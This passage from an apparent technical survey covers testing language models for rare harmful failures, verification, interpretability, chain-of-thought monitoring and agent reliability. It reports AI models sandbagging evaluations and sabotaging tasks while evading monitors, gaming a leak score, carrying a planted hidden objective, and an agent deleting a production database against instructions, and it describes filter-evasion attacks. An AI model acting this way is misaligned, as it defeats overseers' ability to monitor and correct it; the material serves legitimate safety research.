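The forecasts were less accurate on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt in a larger set was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the larger set had only eight times as many prompts as the test set.

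An offensive first word is a narrow measure of harm, but consistent underestimates are worrying in a safety test. The original experiments may have favoured the method because Jones and colleagues generated the queries about each substance from a single set of instructions. Real users' queries are more varied, so a small test set is more likely to miss a rare kind.

Jones and colleagues also assumed that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and they extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. The first assumption matters more when forecasting the worst query than when forecasting an average. Suppose that one query in 10,000 comes from a kind of user who was absent from testing. This hardly changes the average failure rate, but 100,000 queries will include about ten from such users, and any of them could be the worst. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, given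 enough queries, the gap between the worst cases of two distributions can be arbitrarily large even when the distributions are very similar overall, and attackers widen this gap on purpose.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split the queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast failures in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. On new passwords, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version, which barely changed the model, cut it by a factor of about 3 on the WildChat prompts. A model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in the reply, where the score doesn't count it. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies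 from models with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Forecasting requires a value of p for each test query, and measuring a small p by repeated sampling is expensive. Importance sampling makes it cheaper. The tester samples answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the alteration. For k answers x₁ to x_k from the altered model,

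p ≈ (1/k) Σ_i h(x_i) × P(x_i) / A(x_i)

where h(x) is 1 if the judge considers answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and A(x) is the probability that the altered model does.

For example, suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it once in five. Each appearance counts for 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 samples from the altered model, the answer will appear about 100 times, and 100 × 0.0005 / 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. If the tester had taken the 500 samples from the original model, they would have had a 95 per cent chance of never seeing the answer.

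In this ideal case, ordinary sampling would need over a million answers to reach the same precision. In practice, the reduction in sampling is smaller because a model can fail in many ways, each with its own weight. The weights can vary enormously because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5 per cent at each token, always in the same direction, then over 200 tokens the ratio between their probabilities for the whole answer reaches 1.05^200, or about 17,000. A few answers with huge weights can then dominate the estimate.

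Angell and colleagues, whose 10,000-sample experiment showed how much a single answer can miss, used a version of each model with weakened safety behaviour. They kept this version close to the original to limit how much the weights varied. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to harmless questions, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

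Nobody has an independent check on the estimates of the smallest probabilities. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per query and left out queries whose samples contained no failures. One of their estimates was 5 in a trillion, which ordinary sampling could confirm only with hundreds of billions of answers.

### When the two models fail in different ways

The formula is correct on average if the altered model can produce every harmful answer the original can. In practice, its estimates may still be far off if some of those answers are very rare in the altered model. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of one in 20,000. The altered model gives the first kind 20 per cent of the time but the second only once in a million. A run of 500 samples will almost never include the second kind, so the estimate will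 nearly always be about half the true rate. When the second kind does appear, its weight of 50 will raise the estimate to about 10 per cent, a thousand times the true rate.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that an altered model can fail more often and still give worse estimates. The tester can't easily detect the problem, since a typical run looks stable. Drawing some of the samples from the original model partly fixes it. If a tenth come from the original, no weight can exceed 10. This limits how much a rare answer can distort the estimate, but doesn't make the answer much more likely to appear. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the same precaution in a version of importance sampling that favours failure-prone questions instead of failure-prone answers.

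Schwarzer and Niekum raise a different objection, that deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. The danger depends on the behaviour, since harmful text that only the judge reads can do little damage, but an agent with access to real tools could do a great deal.

### How much rewording changes the risk

Because estimating p took little compute, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safety training. Rewording often changed p by several orders of magnitude. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked how to spread xenophobic attitudes, p was about one in 8 million for the original wording and 28 per cent for one of the rewordings.

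Picking the worst of 25 estimates could exaggerate the effect, so they checked 100 of the requests by ordinary sampling, with 100 answers to each version:

| Model | Original requests with a harmful answer | Worst rewordings with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A tester who measured p precisely for one wording would therefore know little about how the model treats the same request when other people word it differently. The wordings in the test have to vary as much as the wordings people use.

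Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among new queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a p no higher than τ, then the chance that at least one of n new queries has a higher p is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The predictions were accurate when the experiment used 30 per cent of the reworded queries to make predictions about the other 70 per cent. But the experiment split the queries at random, so rewordings of nearly every request must have appeared in both groups. This shows that the method can make predictions about new wordings of known requests, which is easier than making predictions about new requests.

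### Judges that see harm where there is none

A judge that wrongly flags harmless answers in testing can make a model look safer in use. Suppose the tester in the first example estimates p by sampling, with a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The true p of one in a million will then look like one in 1,000, and the true p of one in 1,000 will look like two in 1,000. The line through these points rises much more slowly, so the forecast for 100,000 queries falls from 18 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

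False alarms also inflate importance sampling estimates. In the example with 500 samples, the altered model gives a harmless answer 80 per cent of the time and the original practically always does, so each harmless answer has a weight of about 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one of them, the estimate rises by 1.25/500, or 0.0025, which is 25 times the true rate. People should therefore check any flagged answer with a large weight, and there will usually be few of these.

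### Estimates without an altered model or token probabilities

Importance sampling as Angell and colleagues practise it requires the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. Researchers proposed several alternatives in 2026. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, pausing at intervals to move more of the sampling budget to the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in failure. This avoids the problem of two models that fail differently, but identifying those answers still requires access to the model's internal activations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses activations, and suggests that its estimates could serve as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

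*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long answer. The tester tries random prompts, keeps the tenth that produce the longest answers, and makes variations of those, discarding any whose answers are shorter than the shortest one kept. The tester then repeats the process with the new set. After three rounds, the remaining prompts represent the most extreme 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, of the original distribution. If 30 per cent of them reach the target length, the estimated frequency is 0.3 × 1/1,000, or 3 in 10,000.

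The method worked on ten open models and on two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 answers. Eshra and colleagues studied only very long answers and, on the open models, repetitive ones. A program can measure how long or repetitive an answer is, so the tester can tell when a prompt is getting closer to the target. When a model refuses, the tester can't tell this unless the judge can grade how close the model came to complying.

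The random prompts are also artificial. They are made by turning random numbers into tokens from another model's vocabulary, and may not resemble anything a user would write. Eshra and colleagues found that the probabilities varied substantially with the choice of that other model, and warn against reading them as estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in use. The probabilities can be used to rank models tested on the same prompts, but estimating a real service's failure rate requires prompts drawn from its operational profile.

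## Proofs, certified bounds and evidence from inside the network

Testing a sample of prompts supports estimates about similar prompts, but it can't rule out a failure on an untested one or explain why a model fails. A certificate might rule out such failures, because it is a proved or statistically guaranteed bound on a model's behaviour over a stated set or distribution of inputs, including untested ones. Interpretability research might explain failures by examining the inside of a network for the causes of its behaviour. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* defines trustworthiness as certification plus explanation.

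### Proving a property for a whole range of inputs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. For neural networks, the property is usually local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input alters the answer. If f(x) is the class that a network picks for input x, the network is robust at x₀ with radius ε if

f(x) = f(x₀) whenever every number in x is within ε of the same number in x₀

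For a photograph, this means changing the brightness of every pixel by up to ε leaves the label the same. A verifier tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, an input that breaks it.

The simplest proofs pass intervals through the network instead of single numbers. The faulty two-neuron network that returns the absolute value of x computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose it raises an alarm when the output exceeds 1.5. At x = 0 it raises no alarm, and the goal is to prove that this answer is robust with radius 1.

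| | x from −1 to 1 | x from −1 to 0 | x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(−x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Bound on the output | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The upper bound in the first column is 2, which doesn't rule out an alarm. The true maximum is 1, but the interval method adds the two neurons' largest values, which no single input produces together. Splitting the input range at zero fixes this because one neuron is off in each half. The bounds for the two halves together prove that none of the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1 raises an alarm.

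Every neuron that could be either on or off within the range may need its own split, and k such neurons can produce 2^k cases. The best verifiers use tighter bounds than intervals and split only where necessary, but they can't always avoid this growth.

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one can be as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof encodes 3-SAT as a network. 3-SAT is the task of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of such neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. To exclude inputs between 0 and 1,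 a second output adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable, which is zero when the variable is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Deciding whether the first output can reach 1 while the second is zero therefore solves the 3-SAT problem, and every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The worst case doesn't always occur. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four tools solved all 100 of the competition's 3-SAT networks, which had up to 100 variables. When Katz and colleagues first verified their 300-neuron collision-avoidance networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of just under two minutes per question.

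The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties, each about changes to one photograph. Leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their models, but the Qwen model that gave 80 different answers about Richard Feynman has 235 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as VGGNet16.

The type of network matters as well as its size. The competition included two image transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties. A rival tool, ACT, reported proving all 200. But the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the benchmark would probably not expose false claims of proof, and the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network.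 The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that others can check, but they don't yet. For now, an outsider can check a claim of full MC/DC more easily than a claim that a network is robust.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One of the competition's networks labelled 83.5 per cent of small photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0 per cent of all the photographs were labelled correctly and robust to brightness changes of 2 steps out of 255. A similar network trained for changes of 8 steps labelled only 57.2 per cent correctly, and the verifier could certify 35.5 per cent of all the photographs.

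In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied verification to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They slightly varied the numbers that represent each token and bounded the effect on the output. Their typical variations reached only 3 to 7 per cent of the way to the nearest other token, so the certified region around a prompt contained no other prompt. The bounds for the whole model also rely partly on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, so they are not fully proven.

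Certifying all prompts up to a given length would be much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every prompt. Practical proofs therefore need a set of inputs with a compact description, such as all texts that match a pattern. A developer might instead limit how quickly the model's output can change with its input. The paper argues that this would stop the model from focusing sharply on particular words, which it needs to do for some tasks.

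### No formula for a harmless answer

Even with unlimited computing power, engineers would still have to specify what to prove. They can use inequalities to describe safe advice from a collision-avoidance network, because the network has only five inputs and five outputs. Nobody has a formula that separates all of a language model's harmful answers from its harmless ones. "Never mix bleach with ammonia, because it gives off a toxic gas" is a safety warning, but it contains the same facts as instructions for making the gas. Whether an answer is harmful may also depend on who is asking and what they said earlier.

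Researchers usually prove something simpler. For one benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, researchers collected sentences that a chatbot should recognise, such as questions about whether it is human, and generated rewordings of each. They converted each sentence and its rewordings into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The property to be proved was that a small network would put every point in the box into the right class. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving the property in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. But a box can contain points that match no real sentence, and it can leave out rewordings that nobody thought of. The proofs also don't cover the much larger language model that turned the sentences into numbers.

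A developer could use a judge model as the specification and try to prove that the judge would never flag the model's answers. Such a proof would not rule out harmful answers that the judge misses. Some properties have exact definitions, for instance that an agent sends money only to accounts on an approved list. Ordinary software can check such a property every time the agent acts, without any proof about the model.

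### Randomised smoothing

Statistical certificates need only a model's answers, so they work for networks of any size. In return, they allow a small chance of error.

Randomised smoothing turns a classifier into one that is easier to certify. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every number, and takes the most common answer. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" with probability at least p_A, and gives every other answer with probability at most p_B. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the most common answer remains "cat" for any change to the input smaller than

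R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squares of its components, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. A tester who knows only p_A can set p_B to 1 − p_A, which gives R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

In the worst case, a flat boundary separates "cat" from everything else. If the input with noise added lands on the "cat" side with probability p_A, the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A) away, and the input has to move that far before that probability falls to one half.

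For example, let σ be 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "cat", p_A is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, and R is 0.69. Using 100,000 copies raises R only to 1.00. A change of size 0.69 could take one input value most of the way from black to white, but spread evenly over VGGNet16's 150,528 input values, it changes each by less than half of one brightness step. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise.

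The certificate guarantees that the model's answer won't change within a certain radius of a given photograph, though the answer may still be wrong. The guarantee doesn't depend on where the photograph came from, so it still holds if the distribution changes. But each new photograph needs its own certificate, and its radius may be much smaller.

Software can't add bell-curve noise to words, but it can delete them. Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, defends against attackers who add tokens to a harmful request to get it past a filter. It runs the filter on the prompt and on shortened versions, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added up to 20 tokens at the end, one of 21 versions must be the original request, so the method catches any request that the filter would have caught without the added tokens. If the attacker could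 have inserted up to three tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the method needs about 167,000 checks. The guarantee doesn't cover requests that the filter already misses, or attackers who reword the request instead of adding to it.

### Conformal prediction and another meaning of coverage

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Statisticians call this probability "coverage", but it is unrelated to how much of a program the tests have run.

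The tester collects n examples with known answers and scores each right answer by how badly it fits the model's prediction, for instance as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it. If α is the acceptable error rate, the cut-off is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. For each new input, the software returns every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off, and

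P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 examples and an α of 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The Good–Turing estimate relies on the same symmetry.

The guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model will produce long lists. A diagnosis tool that returns twelve possible diseases may have 90 per cent coverage and still be of little use. The 90 per cent is also an average across patients. If nine in ten patients are adults and coverage for them is 94 per cent, coverage for children could be just 54 per cent. If the clinic then started treating only children, its coverage would fall to 54 per cent. The guarantee would not apply to a group absent from the original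 examples.

A chatbot has too many possible answers to list. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto suggested in 2024 that software could divide an answer into claims and delete the least certain ones until all the rest are correct with a chosen probability. People must first label the claims in a set of example answers, and the edited answers may be vague.

### Certificates for a specified distribution of prompts

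Testers can also write a program that generates random prompts, then certify a language model for exactly the distribution of prompts that the program produces. The program might combine a list of questions with random prefixes of the kind attackers use. Isha Chaudhary and colleagues have used this approach to certify limits on bias. As with a failure rate in use, if 300 random prompts produce no failures, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate over the whole distribution is below 1 per cent.

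Testers can only approximate the operational profile, but they can sample exactly from a distribution they wrote themselves. A certificate for that distribution is therefore rigorous, though it may cover prompts that users never send.

When the distribution of prompts changes, the failure rate can exceed the certified limit by an amount that depends on how many of the prompts are new. If 5 per cent of real prompts come from a source that the program left out, and all of them fail, the limit on the overall failure rate rises from 1 per cent to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6 per cent. Attackers can take every prompt from outside the original distribution, where the certificate sets no limit.

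### Reading a network's features

A reviewer who reads "if altitude > 2,500" in a program knows how it treats every altitude, including ones that nobody has tested. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to understand networks in a similar way. Because of superposition, a neuron may serve several features, so they first have to separate them. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rebuilds a layer's activations h from a large dictionary of features:

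h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is its strength, which is zero for all but a few features at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They can then trace how features influence one another and identify circuits, which are groups of features that perform a task together. If they found a circuit that compares dates, they could predict how the model would treat dates outside the test suite. Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model, and some of the auditors who found it used tools of this kind.

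To measure how much of the model's behaviour the features account for, researchers run the model on the rebuilt activations. Let L be the model's normal prediction error, L_d its error when they delete the layer's activations, and L_r its error with the rebuilt ones:

share recovered = (L_d − L_r) / (L_d − L)

If the error is 3.0 for the intact model, 8.0 with the layer deleted and 3.25 with the reconstruction in its place, the share recovered is 95 per cent. That figure overstates the quality of the reconstruction, because deleting a layer does so much damage that even a crude substitute scores well. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations in 2024 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The part that a reconstruction misses might include whatever produces the rare behaviour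 a safety auditor is looking for.

Dictionaries also leave out some of what the model has learned. In the same year, Anthropic extracted 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

The features that a dictionary does contain can be unstable. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which the strongest features of a request concern growing a pathogen culture. After a small change of wording, they concern workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through. Ladner and Althoff tested nine combinations of dictionary and model, with models of up to 2 billion parameters, and compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording. They measured overlap in the same way as for Wang and colleagues'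 lists of experts, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered the average overlap from 1 to between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the combination. Rephrasing the whole sentence lowered it to between 0.13 and 0.54. At 0.13, only four or five of the 20 features stayed the same.

The dictionaries may not be the only cause, because changing one word also changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction 21 per cent of the time. Ladner and Althoff therefore used a verifier to bound how far the rebuilt activations could differ from the real ones under any combination of synonyms. Retraining the dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 reduced this bound by about 90 per cent. Even so, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features, and they had to treat each layer separately because verifiers can't yet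 handle the full model.

Findings about circuits can be fragile too. Earlier researchers had identified two components of GPT-2 that respond to repeated names and given them the same label. On 60 sentences, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each component would keep its attention on the same token when the input varied very slightly. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for one component but on only 1 for the other. A failed proof doesn't show that the component's attention would shift, but the evidence supported the label much better for one component than for the other.

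### Counting the features that tests reach

A tester could use a dictionary of features to define a new kind of coverage:

feature coverage = (features that at least one test activates) / (features in the dictionary)

This would improve on neuron coverage in one important way, because an uncovered feature labelled "doses for children" suggests a question to ask.

The total number of features, however, depends on the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has ten features and the tests activate nine, so coverage is 90 per cent. A larger dictionary might divide each feature into ten narrower ones, and if the same tests activated 45 of these, coverage would be 45 per cent. Even tests that activated every feature in a dictionary would miss whatever the dictionary lacks, such as the other 40 per cent of London's boroughs. Features also combine, and a million of them form about 500 billion pairs. A model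 might discuss medicines well and children well but get children's medicines wrong.

Like neuron coverage, feature coverage doesn't measure whether the answers were right, and developers would have to check it against real faults in the same way. Until then, it is more useful for choosing tests than for deciding when to stop testing.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use monitors, often other models, to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. The text is much easier to read than activations, but it is good evidence only if it reflects what the model is doing.

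This evidence is getting weaker. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

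These findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic and predicts that written reasoning will very probably stop serving its present purpose within a year.

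Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitors relied on written reasoning, and caught 90 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour but only 45 per cent of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. These percentages are hypothetical, but readers would need the real ones to know how much of the difference in flags reflects better behaviour.

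New model designs could move more of the reasoning out of the written chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Interpretability is an obvious candidate, but its dictionaries of model features are incomplete even for much older models.

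### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think developers should aim for proofs despite these difficulties. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what the system's actions would cause, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the outcomes will meet the specification, or that the probability of failure is small.

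This approach wouldn't always require anyone to understand the network. An untrusted model could write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and a simple checker could reject the program if the proof was wrong. A valid proof would cover every input in its scope, including any an attacker might choose. Better AI could also reduce the work that verification takes. Vibecheck's developers used an AI coding assistant to build it in two months, and it came second in the 2026 verification competition.

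Bloomfield and Rushby consider these proposals speculative because they think the understanding that classical assurance requires is currently infeasible for AI. They prefer to surround an AI system with simpler systems that check what it does.

Another of the competition's benchmarks supports their caution. Two tools settled all 80 questions about whether a neural network would keep a small drone stable. But the proofs represented the drone with another neural network, trained to approximate a drone's physics. Engineers can compare that approximation with a real drone and measure the error. For a medical chatbot, the world model would have to predict what patients do after reading an answer, and the specification would have to define the right dose for everyone who might ask.

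## What evaluations of today's models can and cannot stand in for

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will behave acceptably, so developers and customers mostly judge models by evaluations, which run a model on a set of tasks and score the results. Someone who chooses a model for its high score uses the score as a proxy for how the model will behave at work. The usual score is accuracy, the share of tasks the model completes. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how reliable they are, and an agent that does well in a test may behave differently in use.

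### A reliability profile

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures to report alongside accuracy, grouped under four headings. The headings come from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Heading | What the measures compare |
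|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness (3) | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results: calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
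| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each of T tasks several times and records the share of runs that succeed, p_t for task t:

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

Suppose two agents each succeed in half of all runs. The first always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others. Every p_t is 1 or 0, so every term in the sum is 1 and the agent's consistency is 1. The second completes every task half of the time, so every term is 0 and its consistency is 0. A user can find out which tasks the first agent can do and give it only those, but can't rely on the second for any task. An agent that failed every task would also have a consistency of 1, so high consistency isn't good in itself.

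The number of runs affects the score. In five runs, the second agent can't succeed exactly half the time, so it would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. On their website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers explain that they chose to describe the runs they observed rather than estimate the underlying probabilities, so their published scores tend to be a little high. An earlier version of their formula had a worse fault, giving zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree, until four readers pointed out the mistake.

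Prompt robustness compares accuracy before and after someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy with reworded instructions / accuracy with original instructions, 1)

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 68 per cent scores 0.85, the second figure divided by the first. But an agent can still score 1 when rewording changes many of its results. For example, it might complete 70 tasks out of 100, then fail 15 of those after rewording but complete 15 that it had failed before.

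### Stated confidence as a guide to trust

An agent that often fails can still be useful if users can tell which of its answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore asked each agent, after it had finished a task, to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if these ratings match its record, so that it succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would give 0.5. The Brier score reflects both. If c_i is the stated confidence on task i, as a number from 0 to 1, and y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

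Brier score = 1 − (1/T) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

For example, suppose two agents each complete 70 tasks out of 100:

| | States 70% every time | States 90% when right and 20% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which 30 results are wrong. The second agent's percentages are slightly off, but a user can accept every result it rates above 50 per cent and check the rest. Good calibration helps users trust a system as much as it deserves on average, while discrimination helps them decide which answers to trust. An agent's calibration and discrimination may both change when its tasks change.

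### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied the profile to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also used GPT-4o to reword each task in five ways, and made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent.

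Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Across the 15 agents, accuracy averaged over the two benchmarks ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, while reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The figures for three of the agents show where the differences lie:

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Agent with the highest reliability |
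|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Accuracy and reliability scores are hard to compare, because even the least accurate agent already had the top score on some reliability measures. Between the lowest and highest scores in the study, the failure rate falls by 76 per cent and the shortfall from perfect reliability by 58 per cent. Reliability still lags behind accuracy by this measure, but by less than in the raw scores.

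About four-fifths of the difference in reliability between the least and most accurate agents comes from the Brier score, and accuracy alone might explain the most accurate agent's result. An agent that always claimed to be certain would have calibration and Brier scores equal to its accuracy, and a discrimination score of 0.5. The most accurate agent fits this pattern almost exactly, with 0.80 for calibration, 0.81 for Brier and 0.54 for discrimination. The agent with the highest reliability did much better on discrimination, so its confidence ratings help separate good answers from bad ones. Discrimination improved in recent models on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA.

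Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a task. The same agent's reliability can also vary considerably with the type of work. Princeton's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 a reliability of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other. A company can't assume that either figure applies to its own tasks, especially since Rabanser and colleagues connected each model to its tools in only one way per benchmark.

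### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A task's worst violation counts as 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. Rabanser and colleagues report the safety score separately because averaging it with the others would hide rare disasters. If an agent's safety fell from 1.00 to 0.96, its average over four headings would fall by just 0.01, even if the agent now did something catastrophic in one task out of 25. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a reason to stop and investigate.

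Keeping the score separate doesn't entirely solve the problem, because that score is also an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1 per cent. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of violations at each level of severity.

The study also provides little evidence about severe violations that are very rare. It used 26 τ-bench tasks, with 130 ordinary runs per agent. Even if those runs were independent, 130 without a violation would rule out only rates above about 2.3 per cent. GPT-4o decided what counted as a violation and may have missed some. The most common violations on τ-bench were financial, such as refunding the wrong amount.

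Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of several public failures, including one in which Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. This argument relies on hindsight, and a stronger test would measure the profiles of many agents before release and compare them with the failures recorded afterwards. The profile also leaves out deliberate attacks.

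### Tests that reject correct answers

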